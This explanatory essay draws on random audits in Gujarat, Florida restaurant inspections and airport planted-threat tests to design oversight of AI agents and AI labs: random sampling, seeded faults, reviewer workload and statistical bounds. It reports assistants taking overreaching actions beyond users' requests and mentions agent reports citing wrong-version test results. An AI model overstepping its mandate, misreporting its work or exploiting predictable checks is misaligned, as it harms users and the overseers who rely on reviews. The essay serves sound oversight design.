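Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, but 59% of the repeated readings were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

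Plants under the new system also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the study. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face closure if the regulator learned their true emissions.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. But auditors' pollution readings rose abruptly when the accuracy bonus began. At plants under the old system, auditors also became more accurate when the colleges had recently repeated one of their readings, presumably because the auditors realised they could be checked again.

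Most of the false reporting in the experiment seems to have come from the auditors' wish to keep clients, so this does not show that trust had made them careless. But repeating a sample of readings would expose careless auditors as well as dishonest ones, which makes it useful in cooperative relationships, where there may be no bad faith.

The new system cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300 per plant, but they warn that the results could weaken over time if auditors began to collude with the people who repeat their readings.

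Using the same system for AI labs would be harder, because few auditors have the necessary skills and labs would have to share secrets with auditors they had not chosen. But if the six AI companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors choose and pay those auditors directly, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A regulator could keep that arrangement but improve it by having a second team redo a random fifth of each auditor's tests.

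### Random checks and a fixed minimum

A minimum rate of random checks removes the incentive to cheat, even for a reporter with a perfect record, as the inspection game showed. It also helps when nobody is cheating, because someone who has come to trust the reporter can't decide to skip a check.

Software can enforce the rule. When Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, it introduced a system that assigns auditors at random. According to J-PAL, neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits which company. A company that uses an AI agent could similarly have a program select 2% of the agent's completed tasks each week and keep each selected task open until someone records what they checked.

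A minimum rate of checks also requires enough staff to carry them out. State law required Florida's inspectors to visit each restaurant twice a year, and administrative rules required three visits. Jin and Lee report that a labour shortage kept the average below two regular inspections per restaurant in almost every year, and that about 20–40% of restaurants received only one. An organisation should therefore set a rate that its reviewers can meet even in a busy month. Otherwise they will have to drop some checks, probably those on reporters they trust.

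The overseer can publish the rate of checks but should keep their timing secret. In the Gujarat experiment, the plan for colleges to repeat 20% of the readings could be public, but their visits were unannounced. The auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for that day.

Most random checks examine sound work, and if they are infrequent, they may take a long time to find a rare fault. An overseer should therefore add targeted checks where a failure would do the most harm.

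### Planting known faults

Reviewers can complete the required number of checks without paying attention. Seeded tests can measure their attention, and airports have used them for many years. A system called *threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. The planted images also make threats appear more often, which should make screeners less likely to miss them.

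In the largest test of the method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past security. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

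Screeners scored higher on planted images than on covert tests, where they caught 79% of the items. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting someone who catches 90% of planted images to catch 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes items that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle among neatly packed belongings. Programmers might also recognise a planted fault because it does not match the style of the surrounding code. Planting copies of mistakes the agent has made before would make this less likely.

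Comparing individuals fairly also takes many planted faults. About 100 images per screener were enough for a *reliability* of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. An employer using the scores to send people for retraining should aim for at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324 images. The number rose during the study because more screeners scored close to the maximum. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

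A person who reviews 20 changes from AI agents a day, 3% of which contain a planted fault, would see about three planted faults a week and need about 33 weeks to see 100. Most companies would therefore do better to measure a whole team than to rank its members.

Planted faults can also teach bad habits. A screener who reports a suspicious item and learns that it was not planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Covert tests with real items remind screeners that the computer does not plant every threat.

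*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends seeded tests for AI agents, in which the organisation puts known bad outputs and replays of near misses into reviewers' queues. If the right answer to a past case is unclear, someone would first judge it with plenty of time. The organisation could then compare that judgement with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

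*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consequence for poor reviewing. Under its draft scheme, a bank that claims a person approves all of an agent's important actions would have to support the claim with its approval logs. If the logs showed that reviewers accepted almost everything reflexively, the agent would count as more autonomous than the bank had claimed. Reviewers would also receive planted errors, which the system would intercept before they could do harm.

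Neither proposal comes with results. Anthropic's experiment tested reviewers by planting dangerous commands, but each person saw only one, so it could not show whether regular tests keep people alert.

### Practising with failures

A person who has seen a machine fail may check it more carefully than someone who has only heard that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people, using an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could make mistakes. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the evidence, but still not everything they should have.

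Learning about their own mistakes also seemed to help the programmers in the hidden-fault experiment. But the effect may not last, so one training session probably won't be enough. Seeded tests that immediately show reviewers what they missed could repeat the lesson during ordinary work.

The training should include failures that are hard to see. A programmer who practises only on code that crashes may not notice when a report cites real test results from the wrong version. Too many failures in training can make people distrust a reliable agent, so trainers should tell them how often such failures occur in real work.

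### Asking for fewer decisions

If reviewers have too many decisions to make, an organisation can try to give them fewer, more important ones. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds the limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automated rules would handle low-risk, easily reversed actions, while people would decide on actions that are irreversible or unusual, or that affect outsiders. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some of the work for people, so that they keep the skills needed to judge it.

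Yan's experiment from August 2026 shows that reducing the number of requests is not enough. The table compares its three groups, including how they handled the assistant's overreaching actions (those beyond what the user had asked for). People in the third group set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

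| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreaching actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The 35 people who wrote rules faced 245 overreaching actions in total. They blocked 97 and let 148 through. Only 15 of those 148 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Users approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

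People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant asked. If they had then approved overreaching actions at the same rate as the first group, about 95 would have gone through instead of 148, and the rules would have blocked roughly as large a share as individual approval did. The weaker protection therefore came mainly from people approving a larger share of these actions when the assistant asked.

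It is unclear why they approved so much. People who strongly objected to a type of action could choose "never", so the remaining requests may have gone to more permissive users. But this cannot explain the lower blocking rate for the whole group, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Some people also approved actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take (24 of 56 such actions).

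A "never" rule would have worked well for private information, since both of the assistant's attempts to read it went beyond the user's request, but only ten of the 35 people chose one. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. Narrower rules could block fewer necessary actions, for example by allowing messages to people the user has written to before but not to strangers.

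Yan's results come from one short simulation in which nobody could lose real money or data. Some members of the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so an organisation shouldn't judge its oversight by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

### Reading the evidence before the summary

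A reviewer who starts with the agent's summary already knows what the agent expects them to find. Review software could instead show the original request, the changed files and the test results first. The reviewer would write down whether the task looked complete before seeing the agent's summary. Any disagreement between the reviewer's judgment and the summary would be a reason to look again. If the reviewer is an AI monitor, developers can withhold the agent's explanations altogether.

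There is little direct evidence on the order in which people should read agents' reports. Yan cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on interfaces that can reduce over-reliance on an AI system's advice by making people think first. Marusich and colleagues' experiment on explanations did not vary whether people studied the facts first.

Reading the evidence first takes longer, and without a summary a reviewer may not know where to look in a long log. Reading it first therefore makes most sense for the random sample and for actions that are hard to reverse. The evidence must also be able to reveal the fault. In the case of the missing database tables, the new code could not.

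### What 200 clean checks can show

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 actions. A program selects 200 at random, and reviewers find no faults in them. The same reviewers also catch 40 of 50 planted faults, without knowing in advance which cases contain them.

If a share f of the agent's actions is faulty, the chance that 200 random actions include no faulty ones is about

(1 − f)^200

The chance of a clean sample is 5% when the fault rate, f, is about 1.5%. If the fault rate were higher, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 1.5% the *95% upper bound*. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives a quick estimate of this bound.

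But the reviewers caught only 80% of the planted faults, so they might have missed a real one in the sample. The chance that they would find nothing is then

(1 − 0.8f)^200

If about 1.9% of the actions were faulty, the reviewers would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. So even though they found nothing wrong, up to about 190 of the 10,000 actions could be faulty.

That limit depends on how well the planted faults represent real ones. With only 50 planted faults, the reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be as low as two-thirds, and it could be lower still if real faults are harder to spot than planted ones, as real threats seem to be at airports.

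| Share of real faults that reviewers catch | Upper bound on the fault rate | Faulty actions that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | About 150 |
| 80% | 1.9% | About 190 |
| 67% | 2.2% | About 220 |
| 50% | 3.0% | About 300 |

The agent may have made no mistakes. The figures show only how many mistakes the checks have not ruled out. Whether 190 faulty actions would be acceptable depends on what the actions are, since 190 untidy file names matter much less than 190 payments to the wrong people. To reduce the limit to ten, reviewers who catch 80% of faulty actions would have to find none in about 3,200 random checks.

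It is usually better to check dangerous actions separately from the rest. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions could cause serious harm. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten of them. Even if reviewers found no faults in those ten, allowing for faults they might miss, the result would be consistent with a fault rate as high as 32% among dangerous actions. If they instead checked all 500 and found no faults, more than one fault would be unlikely, because they would have only a 4% chance of missing two, provided that missing one did not make them more likely to miss the other.

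The calculation also assumes that the agent did not change during the period and could not predict which actions the program would select. If its developer updated the model after the first 5,000 actions, only about half of the sample would be evidence about the current version.

### How to check a partner without insulting them

An overseer can make requests for raw records less personal by agreeing on the rule for them before any suspicion arises. In Gujarat, for example, the 20% rate was public, and nobody had to suspect a particular auditor of dishonesty before repeating a reading.

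The rule should also apply to every lab, because if an evaluator requests raw records only from labs it distrusts, any lab that receives a request will know it is distrusted. The evaluator can still check some labs more than the minimum, but it should publish in advance the reasons for extra checks, such as a new model or a serious incident.

The person who maintains the relationship should not be the one who decides what to check. Florida's restaurant inspectors report violations, but a separate branch sets the fines, and restaurants can appeal. Jin and Lee cite this as one reason restaurants had little to gain from winning over an inspector. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings were never those plants' auditors, so they had no business with the plants to protect.

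An agreement between a lab and an outside evaluator could combine these rules. A program would select 20 factual claims at random from each risk report, and the lab would provide the raw records behind them. One member of the evaluator's staff would discuss the report with the lab, while a colleague with no regular contact with the lab would check the records. The number of claims checked would stay the same after a clean result. It would also stay the same after the lab admitted an error, so that the lab would not be punished for candour with extra routine checks. A serious error would still need its own investigation.

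One drawback of this separation is that the colleague may misunderstand records that the regular contact could easily explain. The lab should therefore have a chance to answer a finding before the evaluator publishes it. The colleague should decide whether the answer resolves the problem, because the regular contact could accept a friendly explanation and close the case.

Programmers who review AI agents' work can face similar awkwardness with colleagues, because questioning the work may seem like criticism of whoever assigned the task or chose the product. If a program selects the work and sends it to someone else for review, nobody has to explain why they wanted another look.

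None of the experiments above measured whether people feel less insulted by rules like these or whether they remain as candid. An evaluator could test this by introducing such a rule at some labs before others and comparing how many errors the labs volunteer before and after.
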